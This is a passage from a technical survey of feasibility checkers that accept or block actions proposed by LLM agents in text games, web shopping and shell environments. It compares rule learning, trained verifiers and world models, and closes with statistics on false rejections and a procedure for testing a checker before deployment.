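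Ordering rules can also block good alternatives. If every demonstration goes from A to B to C, the checker may reject a move straight from A to C. On a task about identifying the longest-lived animal, OntoGuard scored 91.6 with its ordering rules and 98.5 without them. Each score is the best of three runs, so the gap on this single task could be partly luck. On a circuit task, ReAct outperformed OntoGuard, 88% to 78%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many valid ways to connect the components.

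More demonstrations wouldn't necessarily solve this. A rule stays as long as its score is above the threshold, even if some demonstrations contradict it, so OntoGuard could block a sequence that its own expert had used successfully. Wen and colleagues replay their log and discard any rule that blocks one of its actions. Doing the same with the demonstrations would prevent this problem.

### Blocking what has failed or allowing what has worked

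Every log leaves some situations untested, so a checker needs a default for them. Wen and colleagues' checker allows an action unless it matches a condition linked to past refusals, which mostly risks false acceptances. The opposite default is to allow an action only when past successes show that it will work, which mostly risks false rejections.

Researchers in automated planning have studied the stricter default in detail. Planning programs use an action model, which lists each action's preconditions and effects. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) calls a learned model safe if any plan made with it also works in the real environment. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) introduced the problem of finding plans that work in the real environment using only records of successful plans, when no action is allowed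 to fail.

If an action once succeeded while some fact was false, that fact can't be a precondition. A cautious learner can therefore start by treating every fact as a precondition and remove those that a success rules out. Suppose the agent first cleans a cloth while it is at the sink, the cloth is in its hand, drawer 5 is closed and the bathtub is empty. The learner treats all four facts as necessary. The agent later cleans another cloth with drawer 5 open, so the learner drops the drawer condition. It will still block cleaning whenever there is something in the bathtub, until the log includes a success in that situation.

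This learner never accepts an infeasible action as long as its assumptions hold, because the real preconditions were true in every success and so always stay on the list. However, it may block feasible actions. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), which extends the approach to quantities, treats accepting infeasible actions and blocking feasible ones as separate risks. A model that is too permissive leads to plans that fail, while one that is too strict may leave the planner unable to find a plan for a solvable task.

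The number of examples needed can be small. The 2017 method learned about each specific action separately, so examples of cleaning cloth 1 didn't help it learn about cleaning cloth 2. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extended the method to general actions, such as cleaning any object at any sink. The paper proved that the number of example runs needed to solve future problems with high probability grows in proportion to the potential size of the action model. In experiments on twelve planning-competition domains, the program recovered the real model in every case from at most two runs.

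These guarantees don't carry over to ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. The numeric method assumes the learner has the value of every variable in every state, and the 2017 paper leaves partial observability and random outcomes to future work. If a record built from observations doesn't include weight, for instance, the learner could infer from a log of the agent lifting a mug that the agent can also lift a 50 kg cable spool.

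A single error in the record can also do lasting damage under either default. Suppose the agent successfully cleans a cloth at the sink, but the record wrongly places it at the countertop. The cautious learner removes the real precondition that the agent be at the sink. Wen and colleagues' filter discards the correct rule about the sink because it appears to block an action that was executed. In both cases the checker would then accept cleaning commands from the wrong place. Inspecting the logged action that eliminated a plausible rule is therefore worthwhile before discarding the rule for good.

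The better default depends on how much harm each mistake does. As with unknown facts in the state record, the permissive default makes sense where a refusal wastes only one step. Liu and colleagues defend their stricter checker by arguing that an irreversible invalid action does more harm than replanning. This argument supports OntoGuard's ordering rules more than its physical ones, because an action that the environment refuses normally changes nothing, and the mistakes that end a ScienceWorld run are ones that the simulator carries out.

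The defaults also need different data. Learning from refusals requires an agent that makes mistakes, and Wen and colleagues' agent supplied about three refusals per task in ALFWorld and one in WebShop. A stronger agent would supply fewer, and the log would contain no examples of the rarer mistakes that it still makes. Learning from successes doesn't have this problem, but it needs them in varied situations. If the bathtub is empty every time the agent cleans a cloth, the log will contain no evidence that cleaning also works when the bathtub isn't empty.

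## Learning a checker by trial in the environment or by training a model

A learner with access to the environment can fill the gaps in a log by trying actions and seeing which ones the environment rejects. Another option is to train a language model to judge proposed actions, without writing rules as code.

### Learning from refusals in Zork

Learning from refusals predates LLM agents. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) used the idea in Zork, a text adventure game from the late 1970s. The paper's largest command set had 1,227 entries, made by combining 19 verbs with 62 objects and adding 49 longer commands. Few of these make sense at any one location in the game.

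Their agent used reinforcement learning: it tried commands and gradually came to prefer those that led to points. Alongside it, a second network learned to predict refusals. The labels came from the game, which raises a flag when it can't parse a command and prints replies such as "you cannot take that". The agent stopped considering command a in state s if

e(s, a) − w(s, a) > 0.6,

where e is the predicted refusal signal, between 0 and 1, and w is a margin for uncertainty. The margin is

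w(s, a) = √(β φ(s)ᵀ V_a⁻¹ φ(s)).

φ(s) is the network's numerical description of the state, V_a summarises the states in which the agent has already tried the command, and β sets how cautious the test is. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar states. Suppose e is 0.9 and w is 0.4 after a few refusals. The difference is 0.5, so the command stays available. After more refusals, w falls to 0.1 and the difference rises to 0.8, so the agent drops the command.

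Zahavy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable margin, the checker almost never removes a valid command if the refusal signal is a linear function of φ(s). In their experiments they set β to 0.5 instead of deriving it from the proof, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their results.

In a quest to find a troll, the agent had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent with a hand-picked list of 35. It clearly beat an agent that did not eliminate any commands. In the full game, it scored 44 of 350 points with 131 commands but only 16 with 1,227, so it still did worse with a large command set despite elimination.

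The method learns about each command on a fixed list separately, so it can't judge commands outside the list, which an LLM agent may produce. A follow-up paper, *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), points out that eliminating an action makes it unavailable but doesn't change the value the agent assigns to it. Similarly, a checker around an LLM can stop a bad command, but the model is just as likely to propose it next time.

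### AutoHarness: a checker that a language model writes and revises

Lou and colleagues also learn from refusals, but they produce a program that can check any move written as text. For each game in TextArena, a collection of text games, Gemini-2.5-Flash writes two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the board and returns a move, and `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns True or False. The prompt gives the model the game's name, a description and the move format.

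Each round of learning has three steps:

1. The code plays in ten parallel copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. Play stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. The system samples up to five failed steps, and a component called the critic combines their error messages.
3. Gemini receives the code and the errors and writes a new version.

The error determines which functions Gemini revises. Suppose `propose_action` returns a chess move that exposes the player's own king to attack, and the game rejects it. If `is_legal_action` had returned True for that move, both functions were wrong, so Gemini revises both. If it had returned False, the legality check was right, and Gemini revises only `propose_action`.

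A revision can make the code worse, so the system keeps every version in a tree and chooses which one to revise next. It adapts this search from REx, a code-repair method that Tang and colleagues published in 2024. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) describes REx as a bandit problem, in which choosing a version to revise is like choosing which slot machine to play when the payouts are unknown.

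REx uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to revise. For each version, it keeps a probability distribution over how promising a revision would be. According to *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), these are Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1, and they take the version's pass rate into account. In AutoHarness, this rate is the share of legal moves. The search draws one random number from each distribution and revises the version with the highest draw. It will usually choose a version with 90% legal moves over one with 60%, but it sometimes chooses the weaker version, which helps if revisions no longer improve the stronger one.

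The search ends when every move in the round is legal or time runs out. Lou and colleagues ran it on 145 games, leaving out nine that consist of free conversation. They then tested each program in new games with ten random seeds and up to 1,000 steps, and every move was legal in all 145 games.

The 145 games include many variants, such as 13 versions of Pig Dice and nine of the number puzzle 2048, so the number of distinct rule sets is much smaller. The search took 14.5 rounds on average, but this figure covers only the 32 games that Lou and colleagues chose for full evaluation. Of those, the games that needed the most rounds were chess (64), Othello (62), the arithmetic puzzle Cryptarithm (45) and the card game German Whist (43).

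Of the 145 games, a small-board version of Breakthrough took the most rounds, at 136, although the standard version took two. A "very easy" version of 2048 took 57 rounds, while a "very hard" one took seven. The number of rounds therefore seems to depend heavily on luck as well as on the rules.

### Three ways to use the code

The two functions can support an agent in different ways:

- **Filter:** `propose_action` generates a set of legal moves, and the language model ranks them.
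- **Checker:** The language model proposes a move and `is_legal_action` tests it. If the move fails, the model tries again with a warning that its last move was illegal.
- **Full policy:** The code chooses every move, with no language model involved during play.

Most of the experiments use the checker. The code for the full policy has to play well, so the search scores each version 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's final reward between 0 and 1. A legal game with a reward of 0.4 therefore scores 0.7. This is a harder target, and the search took an average of 89.4 rounds for 16 single-player games.

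The perfect legality score comes from games in which the code supplied the moves. When Gemini-2.5-Flash proposed them and the code only checked, some illegal moves still got through in seven of the 16 single-player games. These are the shares of legal moves in five of the 16:

| Game | Gemini alone | Gemini with checker |
|---|---|---|
| PegJump | 68.0% | 98.3% |
| RushHour | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| FifteenPuzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% |
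| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% |

The checker removed most but not all illegal moves, and Lou and colleagues don't explain why some remained. A likely cause is that `is_legal_action` was learned from moves generated by `propose_action`, while a language model makes different mistakes. The search for PegJump also ended after a single round, which left little chance to find rare errors. The full policy made only legal moves in all 16 games. This fits the explanation, because its moves came from the same code that the search had tested.

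False rejections are a bigger gap in the evidence. Both revision rules apply to moves the game refused, and the paper gives no rule for a legal move that `is_legal_action` rejects. If a chess checker didn't recognise castling, it could block every attempt to castle and still score 100%, because the score counts only illegal moves. Wen and colleagues' replay of executed actions would catch this mistake if the log contained a castling move.

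The functions also receive only the current text of the game. A chess board shows almost everything needed to judge a move, but an ALFWorld observation may not mention what the agent is holding. Using this method in ALFWorld would require passing the state record or the history to the functions as well.

### Training a model to score actions

Code works well when someone can write the environment's rules as conditions. A trained model could instead learn from examples which actions fit a description. *CWM* (Contrastive World Model; Banerjee, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to score actions in ScienceWorld. The score f(s, a) is the log-likelihood of action a given a description of state s, which measures how likely the model is to produce that text. Despite its name, the model doesn't predict what actions do.

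Ordinary fine-tuning would show the model one action at a time and train it to label the action valid or invalid. CWM compares one valid action a⁺ with 16 wrong ones, a₁⁻ to a₁₆⁻, in the same state. Its main loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log [ exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(s, aᵢ⁻)/τ)) ].

When the valid action scores far above all the others, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The temperature τ, set to 0.6, controls how sharply the loss changes with differences between the scores.

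Suppose the valid action scores −2 and the only two wrong ones score −3 and −8. The loss is about 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from the action that scored −3. Training therefore concentrates on wrong actions that score close to the valid one. A second term, with a weight of 0.3, penalises the model if the valid action's score is less than 2 above the average of the wrong ones. Here the difference is 3.5, so the term is zero.

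Training uses three types of wrong actions: commands that changed nothing, commands that ScienceWorld explicitly refused, and commands from other tasks that don't suit the current task, such as heating water when the task is to cool it. The simulator can heat the water, so by the definition used here that command is unhelpful but feasible.

Banerjee compared CWM with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with the untrained model. The test measured how often each one ranked the valid action first:

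| Wrong actions in the test | Test cases | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by ScienceWorld | 225 | 68.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Taken from other tasks | 306 | 86.0% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Valid action with one word changed | 74 | 48.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% |

The main result, a gain of almost seven points in the last row, is five more correct answers out of 74. The actions in that row come from edits such as changing "heat the water" to "cool the water", and the simulator might well execute both the original and the edited action. Only the first row uses actions the environment itself rejected, and CWM and ordinary fine-tuning tie on it. The experiment shows that training helps a great deal, but not that the contrastive loss improves a feasibility check.

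Ranking is also easier than checking. The test measures only whether a valid action scores higher than the wrong ones it is ranked against. A checker has to accept or reject a single proposal, so it needs a cut-off score that works in every state, and Banerjee doesn't set one.

In a second experiment, CWM ranked all the actions that ScienceWorld listed as valid at each step of a task. On familiar types of task, the expert's next action was among the top ten in 60% of steps. An agent restricted to those ten could not take the expert's action in the other 40%, although it might have other useful options. On unfamiliar tasks, the share fell to 49.6%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Banerjee expects that adding CWM to a ReAct agent would cut invalid actions by at least 30–40%, but has not yet tested this.

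### Training on invented mistakes

Successful demonstrations lack mistakes, so Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, had a language model invent some. Their system, VeGAS, works with simulated household robots that see images and choose actions such as "pick up the apple". At each step the agent proposes 16 actions. A second model, the verifier, judges each action five times, writing out its reasoning and then a yes or no. The agent executes the action with the largest share of yes votes.

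The verifier helped only after training. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base model for both agent and verifier, the agent completed 65% of tasks on the benchmark LangR alone, 64% with an untrained verifier and 71% with a trained one. On EB-ALFRED, the figures were 44%, 44% and 49%. With Gemma-3-4B, they were 48%, 48% and 51% on EB-ALFRED. These models have only three or four billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the much stronger models available now.

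Singhi and colleagues created the training data by having OpenAI's o3 model rewrite successful runs to include realistic mistakes. In one example, the correct action is to find a tennis racket, but the altered run has the agent try to pick it up before locating it. Other mistakes involve the wrong object or destination. The o3 model also explained why each action in the original and altered runs was right or wrong. The researchers then trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. Replacing o3 with a much cheaper model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still gave 69% on LangR.

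The labels are therefore one model's predictions of failure rather than observed failures. One of the paper's examples of a violated precondition is turning on a microwave without opening it first, which ordinary microwaves allow. A verifier that learned this as a rule would penalise a feasible action. Running the altered actions in the simulator would reveal such mislabelled actions.

VeGAS also judges whether an action suits the task, not just whether it is feasible. When the task is to take a book to the sofa and the agent proposes looking for an armchair, the verifier answers no, even though its output states that the action would execute. VeGAS always runs the highest-scoring candidate, even if every vote is no, so it never rejects all of them. Turning it into a feasibility checker would require training only on precondition errors and adding a rule for when to reject.

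The verifier doesn't seem to need images. A version that read only the agent's reasoning and proposed action matched the original on LangR and scored 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. Images may be unnecessary because the reasoning describes what the agent sees. This makes the approach more plausible for text environments, though such a verifier would inherit any mistake in the agent's description.

### Predicting the result before acting

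A checker can also base its decision on a text world model, which uses the history of a run to predict the environment's reply to a proposed action. If the model predicts "Nothing happens." for "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1", the checker can reject the command without a rule about sinks.

An early version, *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024), divided the job into predicting whether an action is possible and predicting how it changes the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained models to predict the full reply and whether the task had succeeded. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly:

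| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79.1% |

The near-perfect scores don't show how well the trained model would work as a checker. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, which a realistic checker wouldn't have. The ALFWorld agent that produced the data was given a list of available actions, so its runs may contain few refusals. The paper doesn't report accuracy on refusals separately.

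Li and colleagues tested their world model as a checker only for purchases in WebShop. Buying ends the task, so a mistaken purchase can't be undone. Before each purchase, the world model predicted whether it would succeed. If it predicted success, the agent bought the item. Otherwise, the agent kept shopping. The researchers allowed at most 2, 4, 10 or 50 checks per task.

All seven agents did better with the check at every limit on the number of checks, mostly by one to five percentage points. With about 200 test tasks, a one-point gain is two more successful purchases. GPT-4-turbo improved the most, from a 17.7% success rate to 33.3% with up to two checks, but it reached only 25.6% with up to 50. Li and colleagues attribute such declines to repeated checks, which change the text the agent reads and so push its behaviour away from the behaviour in the world model's training data.

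*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by some of the same researchers, describes the experiment more broadly, saying that the models "simulate the outcome of each action" and that the agent acts only if the prediction is good. The original experiment checked only purchases. WebShop processes a purchase even if the product is wrong, so the experiment tested whether the model could predict an action's success, not its feasibility. The result is evidence that a forecast can prevent some mistaken purchases, but it doesn't show how many infeasible actions a world model would catch.

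The survey also covers WAC, a web agent that comes closer to the reject-and-retry loop. A world model simulates each proposed action, and a judge rates its confidence in the result. If every rating is too low, the agent receives the actions with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones.

World models need far more data than rules do. Their accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while WebShop needed about 70,000. Wen and colleagues used 50 tasks per environment for their rules. A world model's training data must also resemble the behaviour of the agent it will check. In one ScienceWorld test, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the world model and replayed their actions in the real simulator. When the world model had trained only on GPT-4o's runs, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded 0.49 times as often as the agent did normally. The ratio rose to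 0.81 when the same amount of training data came from four different agents.

Forecasts also get worse over longer sequences. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (2024) asked a model whether a series of actions would complete a task, and accuracy fell as the model had to simulate more of the series. Checking one action at a time mostly avoids this problem. However, all the test sequences were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would accept incorrect ones.

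A world model can also be a program. In Lai and colleagues' system, a language model writes Python code that predicts what each available action would do. The system compares each prediction with the real result and asks for a revision when they differ, supplying up to eight errors and 40 recent steps. The predictions appear beside the agent's options and don't block any action. But according to the prompt, the agent skips actions that the code predicts will fail, so a wrong prediction of failure can have the same effect as a false rejection.

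Some agents forecast within their own reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training raised the accuracy of these forecasts from 69.9% to 78.3%. A world model offered as an optional tool can go mostly unused. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the agent chooses at each step whether to simulate an action or execute it, and according to the survey, some agents used the simulation in fewer than 1% of episodes. A check that runs automatically before every action doesn't depend on the agent choosing to use it.

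### What each approach needs

The approaches differ most in the data they need and in how much work it takes to adapt them to a new environment. The last column assumes that the new environment has different rules.

| Approach | Logged runs | Live trials while learning | Source of labels | Model training | Work for a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from logs (Wen and colleagues) | 50 tasks | None after logging | Refusals | None | Collect a log and learn new rules |
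| Action elimination (Zahavy and colleagues) | None | 1–2 million steps in full Zork | Refusals | Small networks | Train again |
| AutoHarness (Lou and colleagues) | None | Up to 1,000 steps in ten parallel games per round | Refusals | None | Run the search again |
| CWM (Banerjee) | About 8,000 state–action pairs | None | Refusals, plus actions from other tasks | 7B model | Collect examples and train again |
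| VeGAS (Singhi and colleagues) | 4,500–6,500 successful runs | None | Another language model | 3B or 4B model | Collect successes, invent errors and train again |
| Text world model (Li and colleagues) | 40,000–70,000 runs | None after logging | The environment's next reply | 7B or 8B model | Collect runs and train again, possibly with several environments in one model |

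## Testing the checker before it may block actions

A checker can block a feasible action or accept an infeasible one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake it makes more often. It therefore helps to measure two rates. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a feasible action, and f the chance that it accepts an infeasible one. The false rejection rate is 1 − t, and a perfect checker has t = 1 and f = 0.

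Estimating them takes a set of state–action pairs that the environment has already labelled by executing or refusing the action. The tester runs the checker on every pair and counts:

t ≈ feasible actions accepted / all feasible actions

f ≈ infeasible actions accepted / all infeasible actions

The test should start from the raw text of each run so that it counts mistakes in the state record as well as in the rules.

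### OntoGuard's accuracy test

Liu and colleagues tested OntoGuard in this way on 400 pairs from ScienceWorld. The 200 valid actions came from expert runs and the 200 invalid ones from a ReAct agent's failures. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to judge the same actions without any rules.

The reported precision is the share of accepted actions that were valid, and recall is the share of valid actions that the checker accepted. Recall is therefore t, but f has to be calculated. OntoGuard accepted 84.5% of the 200 valid actions, or 169. At the reported precision of 98.5%, it accepted about 171.6 actions in total, of which 2.6 were invalid. The actual number of invalid actions accepted must have been two or three, so f is about 0.013.

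| Checker | Precision | Recall | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoGuard | 98.5% | 84.5% | 0.845 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4 unaided | 76.5% | 94.0% | 0.940 | 0.29 |

OntoGuard blocked nearly every infeasible action but also blocked 31 feasible ones. GPT-4, a model from 2023, blocked only 12 feasible actions but let through more than a quarter of the infeasible ones.

These rates are approximate because the test used only 200 actions of each kind. Rejecting 31 of 200 valid actions is consistent with an underlying false rejection rate of about 11% to 21%. The valid actions were all expert moves that advanced the task, whereas a real agent also makes feasible detours that no expert demonstrated. OntoGuard learned its rules from expert runs, so it may well reject a larger share of an agent's feasible actions than of the expert's.

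### Why most rejections can be wrong

The test used equal numbers of valid and invalid actions, but most of what a competent agent proposes is feasible. If p is the share of proposals that are feasible, the share of rejections that are wrong is

p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 900 are feasible. OntoGuard would block 15.5% of the feasible actions, or about 140, and 98.7% of the 100 infeasible ones, or about 99, so about 59% of its rejections would be wrong. If only 700 of the actions were feasible, it would wrongly block about 109 and correctly block about 296, and the share of wrong rejections would drop to 27%.

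| Feasible proposals | OntoGuard's rejections that are wrong | GPT-4's rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 8% |
| 70% | 27% | 16% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 75% | 62% |

GPT-4's rejections are more often correct than OntoGuard's in every row. Its precision is much lower, but precision measures only the actions a checker accepts. The drawback is that GPT-4 accepts about 29 of the 100 infeasible proposals in the 90% case, while OntoGuard accepts one or two.

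The table also shows that the same checker's rejections become less reliable as the agent improves. In the logs that Wen and colleagues collected with GPT-4o, 69% to 80% of actions were feasible, depending on the environment. A stronger agent would be further down the table because more of its actions would be feasible. At 90% feasible, a checker that catches as many infeasible actions as OntoGuard could block only about 1.2% of the feasible ones if nine in ten of its rejections were to be right.

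*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports results for a verifier that judges whole runs after they finish, rather than single actions. On a set of retail tasks where only 40% of runs were correct, the verifier rejected 83 of 137 incorrect runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, so 16% of its rejections were wrong. If 90% of runs had been correct and it had rejected correct and incorrect runs at the same rates as before, 72% of its rejections would have been wrong.

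False rejections also add up over a run. If OntoGuard blocked each feasible action independently with probability 0.155, a run with 15 feasible actions would have a 92% chance of at least one false rejection. *E-valuator* (2025) controls the error rate over the whole run, using a verifier's scores for an agent's actions to limit the chance of flagging a run that would have succeeded. Success differs from feasibility, since a successful run can contain refused actions, but a checker that outputs scores could have a similar limit.

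### What zero false rejections in a log proves

Wen and colleagues' rules look far better on this measure. They keep only rules that block no executed action in the log, so t is exactly 1 on their logs. The true rate of mistakes may still be above zero, and small differences matter when the thing being detected is rare. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is right if the test never gives a false alarm, but only 4.9% are right if it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people.

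If a checker wrongly blocks a share u of feasible actions, the chance that it blocks none of m independent ones is (1 − u)^m, which is at most e^(−um). Setting e^(−um) to 0.05 gives u = ln(20)/m, or about 3/m. A checker with a higher rate would make at least one mistake more than 95% of the time, so this value is the 95% upper bound on the true rate when a test of m actions finds no mistakes. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves the general version, in which the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is ln(1/δ)/m.

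Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without any complications, for samples of more than 30. Applied to Wen and colleagues' logs, it gives:

| Environment | Executed actions | False rejections | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
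| ALFWorld | 644 | 0 | 0.5% |
| TextCraft | 497 | 0 | 0.6% |
| WebShop | 190 | 0 | 1.6% |

These would be good results. Even at the WebShop bound, if 90% of proposals were feasible and the checker caught every infeasible one, only about 12% of rejections would be wrong. However, the logs don't fully satisfy any of the bound's three assumptions: that the checker was fixed before anyone saw the test actions, that the test actions are independent, and that they resemble the actions the checker will meet.

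**The same log produced the rules and tested them.** The filter guaranteed that the remaining rules would make zero errors on the log, whatever their true error rate. Langford gives a looser bound for cases where the same data is used to choose a candidate and test it. This bound divides the 5% chance of error among all the candidates. ALFWorld had 17 candidate rules, which can form 2^17, or 131,072, checkers. Dividing the 5% equally among them raises the bound from 0.5% to ln(131,072/0.05)/644, or 2.3%. For WebShop's eight candidate rules, the bound rises from 1.6% to 4.5%. Even these bounds are too low, because Langford's method requires listing the candidates before seeing the data, and the language model wrote its rules after reading examples from the log.

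**Actions from one run are not independent.** An agent that searches six drawers produces a dozen similar actions, which are weaker evidence than a dozen unrelated ones. A cautious tester can count tasks instead. If a checker blocked no feasible action in 50 new tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of tasks that contain a false rejection.

**Rare actions get little testing.** If only ten of the 644 executed actions were "heat" commands, a rule that wrongly blocked a quarter of all feasible "heat" commands would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The overall bound of 0.5% provides almost no evidence about that rule, because the log consists mostly of other actions.

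**The agent may change.** Wen and colleagues logged a plain ReAct agent, then applied the checker to an agent that also retrieves plans from past successes. In the ALFWorld tests without a checker, the environment refused 17% of the first agent's actions and 26% of the second's, so the two behave differently. The second agent may also try feasible actions that the first never did. The checker also changes behaviour, because an agent whose action was just rejected may propose something it would not otherwise have tried.

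New tasks would deal with the first problem. Running the deployed agent on them would deal with most of the last.

### When the author of the rules also writes the tests

A language model can also generate extra cases to enlarge a test set, but this is risky if the same model wrote the checker. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task. The models could test their programs on their own examples before the researchers ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones.

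In the records that the researchers analysed, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every case they saw, valid or not. On one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The agent's own example of a valid solution didn't include the query, and the example never passed anyway, because the agent had used up its budget for running code.

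In other cases the agent's tests all passed but contained the same mistaken assumption as the program. One program forbade changes to certain source files, even though the task allowed those changes. None of its tests changed those files, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. Extra tests of invalid solutions would not have helped either, since a program can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason.

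Judging a finished task is harder than judging one action, so a feasibility checker should score higher than these percentages. Wen and colleagues' filter would also catch a rule that rejects everything, provided the log contains an executed action of the relevant type. But a narrower faulty rule, such as one that "take" needs an open container, would still pass if every "take" in the tests were from an open drawer.

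Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition to an actual requirement and then running two tests. The checker should still accept after a change that the task permits, and it should reject when the requirement is broken. They did not measure how much this helps, but they applied a related check to their own benchmark, altering one condition at a time in the reference programs to see whether any test case detected the change. For a rule-based checker, the equivalent is to switch off each rule in turn. If switching off a rule changes no verdict in the test set, the test set provides no evidence about what that rule contributes.

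Their audit also removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because their official judging programs were faulty. Most of these programs counted skipped tests as passes. When a checker and a label disagree, the label may be wrong, as when ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for a harmless command.

### Blocking on exact checks and warning on the rest

A checker can apply different policies to different rules. Althoubi (2026) demonstrates this in *Look Before You Leap* with a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. The 1,986 valid commands come from a collection of examples written by people. The 7,944 invalid ones are altered versions, divided equally among four faults: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option such as `--colour`, and an unsupported short option such as `-q`.

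The checker uses the shell to test whether the command parses, checks that the program exists, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text. Together, these tests caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also blocked 10.0% of valid ones. All 198 false rejections came from the option check, and in every case the option was real but missing from the extracted list.

The last column below applies the base-rate formula to these results, assuming that 90% of an agent's commands are valid.

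| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands blocked | Rejections that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program name | 25.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Program name and syntax | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus long options | 73.5% | 2.3% | 22% |
| Both, plus all options except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% | 40% |
| Both, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% | 48% |

The checker's 97.5% precision in the original test is consistent with the 48% in the bottom row because four in five commands in the test were invalid, leaving few valid ones to block. Althoubi also uses precision and recall in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues. In Althoubi's usage, precision is the share of blocked commands that were invalid, and recall is the share of invalid commands that were blocked, which is 1 − f rather than t. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable.

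Some of the other results follow from how Althoubi built the test. The exact checks catch half of all errors because they look for two of the four faults, which are all equally common in the test. Real agents may make more mistakes with options than with program names. In the fourth row, the checker skips options with a single dash and several letters, which can be hard to interpret. Skipping them does not appear to lower the catch rate, but the test could not have shown a drop because none of the invalid commands contained such an option. A sample of 42 commands from a Claude model contained no invalid ones, so the catch rate on real mistakes is unknown.

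Althoubi's proposed design lets the exact checks block a command, while a doubtful option only produces a warning. In the test, 7.0% of valid commands would have triggered a warning, but none would have been blocked. The exact checks can still be wrong, because the syntax check rejects incomplete fragments and the program lookup doesn't find user-defined shortcuts. Althoubi recommends that the checker return no verdict in those cases.

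The same division works in text environments. WebShop's button check is close to exact if the code reads the page correctly, and so is TextCraft's ingredient check once the inventory is known. A rule based on general knowledge, on a language model's reading of the scene or on a few logged examples can warn the agent or record a verdict for later study. It should not block actions until it has passed its own test, because one bad blocking rule can leave an agent stuck.

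### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure tests a finished checker before it goes into use:

1. **Run new tasks.** Freeze the rules and the code that builds the state record. Then run the agent that will be deployed, with the checker switched off, on tasks that played no part in writing or selecting the rules. Include unfamiliar rooms or pages if the agent will meet them.
2. **Count by action type.** For each type, record how many feasible actions the checker would have blocked and how many infeasible ones it would have accepted. To show with 95% confidence that false rejections are below 1%, a type needs about 300 feasible examples without a mistake. A heating task in ALFWorld usually needs only one successful "heat" command, so this could take 300 heating tasks. Where that is too many, the rule can stay a warning, or the tester can try "heat" deliberately in a range of simulated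 states.
3. **Read the disagreements.** For each one, find out whether the rule, the state record or the label was wrong. Add permitted variations of the actions that each rule covers, and switch the rules off one at a time to confirm that the tests notice. If this leads to a change in a rule, repeat the count on tasks that nobody has used yet.
4. **Log verdicts without enforcing them.** During a trial period in normal use, let the environment receive every action and compare its reply with the checker's verdict. This gives the share of rejections that would have been wrong at the agent's real mix of proposals, with no need to assume a value for p. It has to happen before blocking begins, because a blocked action gets no reply to compare.
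5. **Switch on blocking rule by rule.** Start with the exact rules and those that passed with enough examples. Repeat the trial after a change of model, prompt or environment. Where a refused action does no harm, letting a small random sample of rejected actions through will keep the estimate of t up to date.

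## Rejecting an action and asking the agent for another

Blocking an infeasible action helps only if the agent then proposes a feasible one. This depends largely on the message the checker sends back.
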